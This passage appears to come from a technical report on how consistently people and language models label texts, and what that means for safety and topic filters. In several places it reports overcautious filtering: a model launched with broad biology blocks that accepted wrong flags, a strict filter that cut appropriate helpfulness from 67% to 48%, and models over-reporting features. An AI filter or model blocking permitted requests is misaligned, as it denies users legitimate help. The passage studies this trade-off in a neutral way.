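Confidence mostly reflects how many other people would give the same answer. People who gave the majority answer on a given item tended to be more confident than those who gave the minority one. Letting people answer "unsure" would therefore probably remove more minority answers than majority ones and make people seem to agree more than they do. It also wouldn't catch mistakes that most people share. Koriat and Sorka cite earlier studies of general-knowledge questions that most people got wrong, in which people who answered wrongly were more confident than those who answered correctly.

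### Abstaining and passing cases on

"Unsure" records a judgment about a text, whereas abstaining leaves the decision to someone else. Abstaining on borderline texts raises agreement on the texts that remain. In the earlier example, where half of the texts were borderline, abstaining on all of them would raise agreement from 81.5% to 98% but leave half of the texts without a label. An accuracy figure for a filter that abstains is therefore of little use unless its makers also report how often it abstains.

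Someone still has to decide the difficult cases. He, Cheng and colleagues sent 17.8% of all their cases to adjudication, including 932 where the two annotators agreed but an AI model didn't. For each one, a lead adjudicator and a second AI model proposed labels, and three other annotators voted without knowing who had proposed which. These four extra judgments per case added over a third to the number of human judgments in the initial labeling. That may be reasonable for a dataset, but it would take too long when a user is waiting for a chatbot's reply.

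### Moving the cut-off

A filter's designer can also accept errors near the boundary but choose which kind to make. In the cut-off model, suppose a filter's cut-off is two standard deviations below the annotators' mean cut-off. At most 2.3% of annotators would flag any given text that it passes. But it flags every text between its own cut-off and the annotators' mean, even though most annotators would pass most of these. Anthropic accepted errors of this kind when it launched Fable 5 with broad blocks on biology.

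When a filter's cut-off moves away from the dangerous end, the number of additional legitimate requests it blocks depends on how many texts lie between the old cut-off and the new one. If most requests are harmless, there will probably be more texts at each step away from the dangerous end, so each step will block more legitimate requests than the last. Annotators who apply the new cut-off will still disagree about texts close to it, but those texts are milder than the ones near the old cut-off, so wrongly passing one does less harm.

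A comparison of filters by He, Cheng and colleagues shows how large the trade-off can be. Without a filter, an AI model averaged 76% across five tests of whether it avoided harmful answers, and 67% across four tests that also measured whether it helped appropriately. A strict filter called GR-Omni-7B, which checked requests before the model answered, raised the first score to 93% but lowered the second to 48%. Another filter, JudiAct, scored 86% and 70%. JudiAct could respond with a warning or a request for clarification, while GR-Omni-7B could only allow or refuse. The filters were also trained differently, so the range of responses may not explain the whole difference.

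## How consistently language models assign topics

Language models now do much of the labeling that researchers used to give to people. We can measure their consistency by comparing a model's labels with people's, with another model's, or with its own from another run. A model's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on 75% of texts, a model that agrees with each of them on 75% is doing about as well as another person would.

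### Treating a model as one more annotator

A fairer test is whether the model disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical procedure for this that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts. It leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each text, whether the model or that person better matches the others.

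Suppose two virologists and the model label the vaccine question biology, while a doctor labels it medicine. With the doctor left out, the model matches both virologists and the doctor matches neither, so the model wins. With one virologist left out, the model and that virologist each match the other virologist but not the doctor, so they tie, which counts as a win for both.

When the model is compared with a person, each one's score is the share of texts on which they win or tie. The model beats the person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus a small allowance, such as 0.1, for the lower cost of using a model. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

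This procedure requires the same people to label all the texts, which often doesn't happen. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead takes three human labels for each text, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. It allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, so if people's alpha is 0.60 (a disagreement of 0.40), alpha can fall to 0.56 and still be within the limit.

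The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model had its best prompt. All the models passed on one text dataset where agreement between people (alpha) was 0.72, but none passed on another where it was 0.90. On DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, alpha between people was 0.20. Swapping in a model's labels lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16 for ten of the eleven models.

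One image dataset came with known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test picks out accurate models. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A pass means less when people agree poorly. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when people's alpha was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), three people and six models labeled 50 transcripts for how a chatbot responded to a pushy user. Four of the six models passed the leave-one-out test against the people's original labels, which had an alpha of 0.46. Parikh then corrected the people's labels using a single set of rules, which raised their alpha to 0.79. None of the six models passed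 against the corrected labels, although the models' own labels hadn't changed.

### Models compared with people

Several studies have used models to sort chatbot messages by subject, which is close to what a topic filter does. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a model and two people sorted 100 requests for advice into seven topics. The people agreed with each other on 76% of requests (a kappa of 0.72), and the model agreed with each of them on 67% (0.61). With 25 narrower topics, the kappa between the two people was only slightly lower, at 0.70, but the model's kappas with them fell to 0.55 and 0.57.

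With seven topics, the paper's model disagreed with each person on 33 of the 100 requests, while the people disagreed with each other on only 24. The model therefore doesn't meet the extra-annotator standard, although the paper says that it "sits inside the interannotator envelope". A sample of 100 is too small to measure the gap precisely.

*ShareChat* (2025) reports that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 82% accurate at sorting 100 messages into 24 topics. Two of the paper's authors had labeled the same messages, with a kappa of 0.70, and then resolved their disagreements to produce the reference labels. The accuracy and kappa figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that the model did better than the people. If the two authors initially agreed on about 75% of messages, which is consistent with their kappa, and settled each dispute in favor of one of them, they would have matched the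 final labels about 88% of the time on average, compared with the model's 82%.

People found a similar task much harder in OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, which also had 24 topics. According to a commentary, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study checked its classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the human annotators' kappa for topic was only 0.46. When people agree this little, a mismatch between the model and one annotator is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Other researchers have since applied OpenAI's topics and prompt to donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, in a 2026 paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*. Using the same scheme makes the results comparable but carries over any unclear categories.

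Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, made a much broader comparison. They took 100 texts and one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies. The questions included whether a text is about fiscal policy and whether it contains moral rhetoric. The three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 models each labeled every text separately. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Another 165 crowd workers labeled 20 texts each. All the people and models used the same codebooks, which the authors had reconstructed from the published articles with a model's help.

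Agreement among the three people, measured by alpha, ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. In the seven studies where they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the people's alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Crowd workers agreed with the authors less than the models did.

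A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 68% of texts, but a model that is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, will agree with each of them on 77%.

Models disagreed more often on texts that people also disagreed on. In the studies with higher agreement, two models chosen at random gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25% of the time when they weren't. Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label texts from two of the studies. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where models agreed most, and 60% of the time on the texts where models agreed least.

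The main limitation is that the three authors had no training, practice round or discussion of difficult cases. A trained team would probably have agreed more, and the models would have had a higher standard to meet. The authors acknowledge this and partly address it by repeating the comparison on three other datasets with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written. On the two datasets that allowed a comparison with the original coders, the authors were about as consistent as those coders (0.51 against 0.45, and 0.55 against 0.56). GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders almost as well as those coders agreed with each other.

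Recent models seem able to match careful people who have only a codebook. "Observational equivalence" still overstates this, because two annotators can agree equally well with a third and make different mistakes. The evidence is also limited for rare categories. In four of the 14 studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, so a few texts could change alpha a lot.

### How much the codebook contributes

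Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one of their weaker codebooks, for recognizing discussion of an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among people rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

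This result is more encouraging than those of the indexing experiments in which definitions did little to help novices. But the three people had seen the texts before and had written the codebook themselves. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence, although the new rules might work less well on new texts.

Parikh gave the same six models two sets of instructions for judging whether the chatbot in each of 198 transcripts had held its position or given in. With the first set, the models' kappas with Parikh's own labels were 0.68 to 0.81. The second set was a codebook that Parikh wrote after closely reading 40 other transcripts, then revised once where the models' labels showed that a definition was unclear. With the codebook, the kappas were 0.84 to 0.91.

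The models' general ability can't explain the rise, since it was the same both times. However, Parikh wrote both the codebook and the reference labels, so the codebook may have helped mainly by describing one person's judgment more exactly. This would be a problem for a study of what most people think, but less so for a company that wants a model to apply the company's policy.

The benefit of better instructions depends on what they replace. Nakamura and colleagues tested seven models on 64 versions of each prompt, made by switching six components on or off. Classification rules helped most, but raised agreement with people by only about three percentage points. Giving the model a role to play raised it by about one point.

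### Models compared with each other

Models agreed with each other much less than people did in a study of anthropological texts. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) used 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Two people and seven models decided whether participants sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in synchrony. Mean kappa was 0.57 between the people and 0.23 between the models. The people's kappa was 0.92 for singing and 0.79 for dancing, but 0.25 for other synchronized movement.

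Five of the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-OSS 120B and Perplexity Sonar. The other two, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B, were very small and may account for much of the gap. Llama marked a feature as present in more than 98% of the cases where it was absent, so its kappa with any other annotator would be near zero. Seven models form 21 pairs, and 11 of those include Llama or Qwen. If all 11 scored zero, the other ten would average 0.48. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the overall average may be a poor measure of agreement among the stronger models.

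Most models tended to report features that were absent, whereas people tended to miss features that were present. Even the best models reported absent features more often than people did. A filter with the same tendency would flag too many harmless requests.

Agreement was higher, but still far from complete, when Fabes (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash assign one of six primary topics to each of 5,504 Reddit posts from communities about AI companions in *Me and My Bot*. All three models chose the same topic for 49.3% of posts, two of the three agreed on 40.9%, and all three differed on 9.8%. Some posts clearly fit more than one topic. For example, a post by a user mourning a companion whose personality changed after an app update could be about the relationship, the change or the technology.

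Fabes reports a kappa of 0.60, which looks too high. The results imply that two models agreed on about 63% of posts, which would give a kappa of about 0.53 with this mix of topics. The published figure may leave out the posts on which all three models differed. Fabes also checked 125 posts personally and agreed with the models on about 87% of codes, including those for emotion and for whether the post was about the user's own bot. Without a second person's labels, we can't tell whether the models disagreed more than people would have.

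Models can also agree with each other more than people do. On Parikh's 50 transcripts, the six models had an alpha of 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the three people.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports the highest agreement, using a new benchmark called ContentBench. It contains 1,000 invented social media posts about research, each labeled as praise, criticism, sarcasm, a question or a procedural remark. The best inexpensive models matched the reference labels on 97% to 99% of posts. But a post entered the benchmark only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had all given it the same label, which excluded borderline posts.

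In the half of the benchmark that covers all five categories, this rule removed only 18 of 518 candidates. The posts were probably clear mostly because models wrote each one to fit a category and to be easy for a person to interpret. Real messages aren't written with those aims, and Haman limits the conclusion to clearly classifiable cases.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

Two models that agree may both be wrong, and this is more likely when they tend to mislabel the same texts. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of texts in a yes-or-no task. If their errors are independent, the models will agree on 82% of texts, and 1.2% of the agreed labels will be wrong. If instead half of each model's errors fall on the same texts, the models will agree more often, on 90% of texts, but 5.6% of the agreed labels will be wrong.

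*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models with similar characteristics. Choosing models from different companies, as Fabes did to avoid shared misreadings, may therefore help less than expected.

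In a text-labeling example from ContentBench, a post sarcastically praised a study for a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Of 59 models, 11 recognized the sarcasm and 48 labeled the post as genuine praise. Two of these models chosen at random would agree about the post 69% of the time, and in 95% of those cases both would be wrong.

Forecasting provides weaker evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes. But forecasting errors can correlate without any of these causes. If two forecasters independently give every event a 50% chance, their errors will be perfectly correlated, because each event turns out the same way for both.

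Models that share training don't always assign the same labels, though. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used three models trained to detect unsafe content, Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, to label more than a million requests and responses about images. These guard models frequently reached different decisions about the same item. They disagreed more than we might expect from the general-purpose models, which conflicted on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails texts.

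The guards probably disagreed partly because they had no common codebook and seem to apply different standards of safety. The images probably added to the disagreement, since Qwen3Guard couldn't process them and Llama Guard 4 was weak at judging them. Llama Guard 4's average F1 on five tests with images was 42%, compared with 78% for GuardReasoner-VL. The gap was smaller on four text-only tests, where Llama Guard 4 scored 74% and GuardReasoner-VL 81%.

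The three guards' agreement was still informative. On data with existing reference labels, 96.6% of the responses that all three called unsafe were labelled unsafe, but so were 6.6% of those that all three called safe. If people reviewed only the items on which the guards disagreed, they would miss that 6.6%. The check of MEDLINE's indexing software had the same limitation. Nakamura and colleagues sensibly recommend that people label a random sample of texts first, then the ones on which models disagree.

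### One model compared with itself

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much seven models' labels changed between runs and between prompts. They ran each model ten times with its usual randomness switched on and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. They also tested the 64 prompts, and we can use their results to calculate how often two randomly chosen prompts give different labels.

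| Model | Label changed in ten runs: people agreed | Label changed in ten runs: people disagreed | Two prompts differ: people agreed | Two prompts differ: people disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11% | 41% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 31% | 8% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 2% | 5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
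| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% | 6% | 16% |

The figures for prompt sensitivity come from the seven studies where people agreed most. In those studies, every model except Mistral 7B was more sensitive to the prompt on texts that people disagreed about.

Repeated runs are a less reliable way to identify difficult texts. They work well for GPT-OSS 20B, but Gemma 3 27B almost never changed its label between runs, even on texts that people disagreed about. On those texts, its labels differed between two prompts 16% of the time. A team that ran Gemma ten times with one prompt could easily mistake its consistent labels for certainty.

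Haman cites research in which the order of items, and labeling several at once, affected cheaper models more than stronger ones. The order of categories in the prompt is worth testing separately, because models sometimes favor options in particular positions when they answer multiple-choice questions. A simple test is to label the same texts several times with the categories shuffled and count how many labels change.

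In the study of rituals, taking a majority vote over ten runs of the same model typically raised F1 by only 0.01 or 0.02. Nakamura and colleagues gained more by voting across different models, which raised agreement (alpha) with individual people by 0.07 on average, about as much as the 0.08 from voting across people.

Consistency can also change over time, because companies update and withdraw the models they sell access to. Haman therefore treats any test of such a model as a snapshot. Anyone who relies on such a model for labeling should keep a fixed set of texts, including borderline ones, and have the model label them again whenever the model or the prompt changes.

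## Whether human agreement limits a classifier's accuracy

Many people who build classifiers believe that human agreement sets a ceiling on accuracy, so that if two people agree on only 82% of the texts they label, no program could be more than 82% accurate. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched for the origin of this idea with the help of a professional literature search service. They found several papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, but none that cites any support for it.

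The papers they quote don't all make the same claim. One calls agreement the upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", while another calls it an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier". A classifier can label every text correctly and still get a low score, if the reference labels are wrong. So we need to ask separately whether disagreement limits:

- the classifier's score when one annotator supplies the reference labels
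- its score when a majority vote supplies them
- its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the true label.

### Two annotators who agree on 82% of texts

Suppose there are two categories and every text has a true label. Each annotator gives the true label with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

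If agreement is 82%, each annotator is right 90% of the time, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. (An accuracy of 10% also solves the equation, but people who are wrong that often have probably swapped the categories.)

If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a perfect classifier scores 90% against one annotator. A majority of three annotators is right when at least two of them are, which happens 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time, and this is also the classifier's score against the majority. Disagreement limits both scores because no classifier can predict random slips, but it doesn't limit the classifier's actual accuracy, which is 100% here.

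Even the score against one annotator can be higher than 82%, because a perfect classifier adds no mistakes of its own to the annotator's.

If annotators are 90% accurate, a classifier with accuracy c scores 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) against one of them. A classifier that is also 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is 95% accurate scores 86%. Someone who believed that 82% was the highest possible score might stop improving a classifier that still gets one text in ten wrong.

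Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84. They searched specifically for such systems, so we can't infer from the number how common they are. The comparisons are inexact where researchers used kappa for the annotators and F1 for the system, because the two match only when chance agreement is close to zero.

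### When annotators make the same mistakes

An agreement rate of 82% doesn't imply 90% accuracy if annotators share mistakes. Suppose a codebook says that any text about viruses is biology, and 10% of the texts are about computer viruses. Every annotator mislabels those texts. If they also make enough independent mistakes on the other texts to bring overall agreement to 82%, their accuracy is below 90%.

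| | Independent mistakes only | Misleading codebook |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement between two annotators | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy of each annotator | 90% | 80% |
| Perfect classifier, scored against one annotator | 90% | 80% |
| Perfect classifier, scored against a majority of three | 97% | 87% |
| Classifier that makes only the codebook's mistake, scored against a majority of three | – | 97% |

With the misleading codebook, the perfect classifier's score against the annotators' labels is slightly lower than the annotators' agreement with each other. A classifier that copies the codebook's mistake scores ten points higher than the perfect one, even though it is only 90% accurate. Adding annotators who use the same codebook wouldn't help much, because the perfect classifier could never score more than 90% against their majority label. High agreement can't rule out a shared mistake, whether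 among annotators or language models.

### A bound that needs less than independence

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived a limit on annotators' accuracy without assuming that their mistakes are independent. They assume only that an annotator is at least as likely to be right about a text when another annotator is right about it as when the other is wrong. This assumption is usually reasonable, because people tend to find the same texts easy.

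The proof is short. If two annotators each have accuracy a and their mistakes are independent, both are right about a² of the texts. Under the weaker assumption, both are right about at least that many. They agree whenever both are right, so agreement is at least a², which means that:

a ≤ √agreement

When two annotators agree on 82% of texts, the limit on their accuracy is 90.6%. If their mistakes are independent, their true accuracy is 90%. The limit is slightly higher because it ignores the 1% of texts on which both annotators are wrong and therefore agree. With the misleading codebook, their true accuracy is 80%, so the limit still holds but is much less informative. A high limit doesn't show that annotators are accurate, because annotators who agree on every text have a limit of 100% and could still all be wrong.

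If annotators differ in accuracy, the bound applies to their average accuracy and is calculated from the average agreement over all pairs, including each annotator paired with themselves. Xu and colleagues also use a tighter figure that leaves out the self-pairs, but it can be too low when there are few annotators. For example, if one annotator is perfect and another guesses, they agree half the time, which gives a tighter figure of 71% even though their average accuracy is 75%.

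A second theorem is that a classifier's score against human labels can't exceed its accuracy if, when the human label is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the true label as to repeat the mistake. When the human label is right, a classifier that matches it is also right, so those texts add equally to score and accuracy. When the human label is wrong, repeating the mistake adds to the score and giving the true label adds to accuracy, so under this condition accuracy rises by at least as much as the score.

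In the example with independent mistakes, a classifier that is 95% accurate scores 92.5% against a majority of three. The classifier that copies the codebook's mistake does not meet the condition, so its 97% score overstates its 90% accuracy.

Together, the theorems can be used to show that a classifier is more accurate than the average annotator, even when the true labels are unknown. The classifier passes this test if its score against the annotators' majority labels exceeds the upper limit on their average accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied the test to 10,000 pairs of sentences that people had labeled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators' average accuracy could be at most 90.4%, and a language model called SemBERT scored 91.9%.

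The conclusion depends on the assumptions, which Xu and colleagues could check only where they knew the answers. They had ten people judge which color or shape was most common in a set of images, and both assumptions held. In the published version, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) warn that the assumptions could fail if annotators collude, and recommend collecting some true labels where possible. A misleading codebook can also make the assumptions fail.

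### Tweets and simulated annotators

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, used data to argue that agreement between annotators is approximately an upper bound on classifier performance. People labeled more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and labeled some of them twice. The researchers then trained classifiers, adding 10,000 tweets at a time, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure both the annotators and the classifiers.

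| Language | Agreement between annotators | Classifier's best result | Tweets used for that result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 (still rising) | about 90,000 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 | 150,000 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 | 70,000 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 | 40,000 |

The Polish and Slovenian classifiers stopped improving just below the annotators' agreement, as we would expect if agreement limited accuracy. But the Bulgarian classifier slightly exceeded its annotators' agreement, as did a German classifier and one for tweets about the stock market. When measured by F1, the Polish and Slovenian classifiers exceeded it too.

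Mozetič and colleagues reply that when alpha is below 0.4, agreement is a poor guide to the difficulty of the task, which would exclude the Bulgarian and German cases. They also point out that few of the stock market tweets had two labels. These explanations may be correct, but setting aside the exceptions makes the claim of a ceiling hard to refute. The plateaus may also be due to the classifiers, nearly all of which were support vector machines. A better method might have kept improving with the same labels.

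*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show how a classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of flagging a certain text. Two annotators then agree about it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A classifier can learn the more likely answer from many noisy labels, and if it always flags the text, it agrees with each annotator 70% of the time.

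In the first experiment, two simulated annotators each labeled half of 1,000 training examples. A simple classifier trained on these labels averaged an F1 of 0.67 against the two annotators on new examples, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58.

More realistic simulations then varied how noisy the annotators were, how much stricter one was than the other, and how much their decisions depended on information that the classifier didn't have. The classifier beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. It did so even when the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, differed slightly in strictness and used some information that the classifier lacked.

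A difference in strictness between annotators helped the classifier, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The classifier fell short in eight combinations. It lacked information in all eight and also chose its answers partly at random in seven.

We can't infer from the figure of 46 out of 54 how often real classifiers will exceed human agreement, because Richie and colleagues chose which conditions to simulate. But one counterexample is enough to refute a strict ceiling, and there are some from real classifiers. For example, some language models agreed with Nakamura and colleagues more than those three people agreed with each other.

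Human agreement is still a rough guide to how well a classifier will score. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen examined, including those that scored below human agreement, the correlation between agreement and score was 0.51. Richie and colleagues suggest that this correlation, together with the weakness of older classifiers, made agreement look like a limit on accuracy.

### A ceiling for each text

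If a share p of annotators would flag a text, a classifier can expect to match a randomly chosen annotator at most p or 1 − p of the time, whichever is larger. For the text that 70% of annotators would flag, this limit is 70%. The average of these limits over all texts is the actual limit on a classifier's expected score against one annotator.

Two datasets with the same agreement can have different ceilings on classifier accuracy. Suppose that in one dataset, 90% of annotators give the same answer on any given text. Agreement is 82% and the ceiling is 90%, which rises to 97.2% if each label is the majority vote of three annotators. In another dataset, annotators are unanimous about 64% of texts and evenly split on the other 36%. Agreement is again 82% (64% plus half of 36%), but the ceiling is also 82%. Using the majority vote of three doesn't raise it, because on an evenly split text the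 majority is as unpredictable as a single annotator.

With two categories, an agreement of 82% means that the ceiling on a classifier's score against one annotator is between 82% and 90%. Agreement is therefore the *lowest* value this ceiling can take, which is nearly the opposite of the usual claim.

To find the ceiling on a classifier's accuracy, we need to know how annotators divide on each text, which is hard to estimate from a few labels. If 70% of all annotators would flag a text, three chosen at random will be unanimous 37% of the time, and the text will look clear when it isn't. This makes the estimated ceiling too high. Careless labels make it too low, because they make clear texts look contested.

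Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, showed that estimates of the lowest possible error rate depend heavily on the method. The main dataset, GoEmotions, averages only 3.4 annotators per text. With its emotions merged into seven categories, a classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time, and estimates of the lowest possible rate ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%. So the classifier might have a lot of room for improvement or none. The highest estimate implies that it was already better than the best possible classifier, which Inoshita treats as a sign that the estimate is faulty.

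After further adjustments, including an attempt to remove careless labels, estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. The only claim that held up in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. That figure applies only to a particular group of annotators working with particular instructions, context and categories. A clearer codebook could remove some of the error counted as unavoidable.

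A dataset can also be too small and contested to show that one classifier is better than another. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, examined 343 web pages that people had labeled for how controversial they were. Foley simulated human answers in several ways, such as drawing one of each page's existing labels at random. He scored the simulated answers by AUC, the probability of ranking a controversial page above an uncontroversial one. The median AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the simulation. The best published classifier had reached 0.856, so Foley advised against believing further improvements without more labels.

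Human agreement limits what the test can measure, so a classifier could keep improving without the test detecting it. A classifier could also score above the level of human agreement, because predicting the typical label is less noisy than simulating a person by drawing one label at random.

### What "true" means for a vague category

Accuracy requires a true label. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) questions the common assumption that one always exists. Whether a text has a true topic or safety label depends on what the label means.

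If "dangerous" means that an answer would make it much easier for someone to grow a virus, then the label is factually right or wrong, though it may be hard to discover which. Every annotator could be wrong, and a classifier could in principle do better than all of them.

If a codebook defines "biology", the true label for a text is the one that follows from the codebook. A classifier that follows the codebook more closely than people do can therefore be more accurate than they are.

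When the codebook doesn't settle the label, as with the question about steel for the vaccine tanks, there is no further fact about the topic to discover. We could define the true label as the answer most members of some group would give, or as the decision of whoever is responsible for the policy. "Accuracy" would then mean how well the classifier predicts those people's judgments, so the same classifier could be more or less accurate if we chose different people.

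The accuracy figure is clearer if it excludes texts with no settled answer and the classifier's treatment of them is reported separately. Suppose 5% of texts are of this kind and their reference labels are effectively coin flips. A classifier that is right about every other text will score about 97.5%, losing 2.5 points for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Label errors and rare topics

For a rare topic, a low rate of label errors can make an excellent filter look poor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages belong to a topic, and the reference labels miss 10% of these and wrongly mark 1% of the rest as belonging to it.

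| | Labeled as in the topic | Labeled as outside it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Really in the topic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really outside it | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

A perfect filter flags exactly the 100 messages in the first row. Of these, 90 are labeled as belonging to the topic, so its measured precision is 90%. But 189 messages have that label in total, so its measured recall is about 48% (90 of 189). Its makers would think it misses about half of the messages it should catch, although it misses none.

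They might then try to raise recall by making the filter match the labels more closely. A filter that flagged all 189 labeled messages would get perfect scores against those labels, but more than half of its flags would be wrong.

As usual with a rare topic, percent agreement barely reflects these errors. Two annotators who made independent errors at these rates would agree on 97.9% of messages, though their kappa would be only 0.42. If the errors are independent, the perfect filter would have a measured precision and recall of about 97% against the majority vote of three such annotators, because two annotators would rarely mark the same harmless message. But if all the annotators wrongly mark the same 99 messages, measured recall will stay near 50% however many of them vote.

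### Correcting for known label errors

If we know how often the labels are wrong, we can sometimes correct for it without relabeling anything. Rogan and Gladen published the basic method in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a compact derivation, which starts from the two ways in which a message can be marked:

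marked share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Recall and false positive rate here describe the labels, not the filter. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (marked share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example, the labels mark 1.89% of messages. The formula gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.01, which matches the true share of 1%.

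*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI models that mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. It shows that imperfect marking overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates in the message example, the labels would overstate the share of any topic that made up less than about 9% of messages.

We can correct the filter's scores by applying the formula separately to the messages it flags and those it passes. The labels mark 90% of the flagged messages, and (0.90 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 1, so all of the flags are right. They mark 1% of the passed messages, and (0.01 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0, so the filter has missed nothing. Medical researchers have long used similar corrections when judging a new test against an imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*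 (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two such methods, by Staquet and by Brenner.

For rare topics, the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. Suppose the makers estimate this rate from 1,000 harmless messages and find 10 wrongly labeled as belonging to the topic. The estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, the corrected share of messages in the topic falls from about 1.6% to about 0.1%. With a false positive rate of 2%, the corrected share would be negative.

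The correction also becomes unstable when the labels are barely better than guesses, because the formula divides by recall minus false positive rate, which is then close to zero. If that difference is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the marked share becomes an error of ten points in the result.

Error rates measured on one set of texts may not apply to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. For biology, one judge's recall minus its false positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one corrected comparison put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. A filter's developers could make a similar mistake by measuring label errors on ordinary messages and applying the result to borderline ones, where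 errors are more common.

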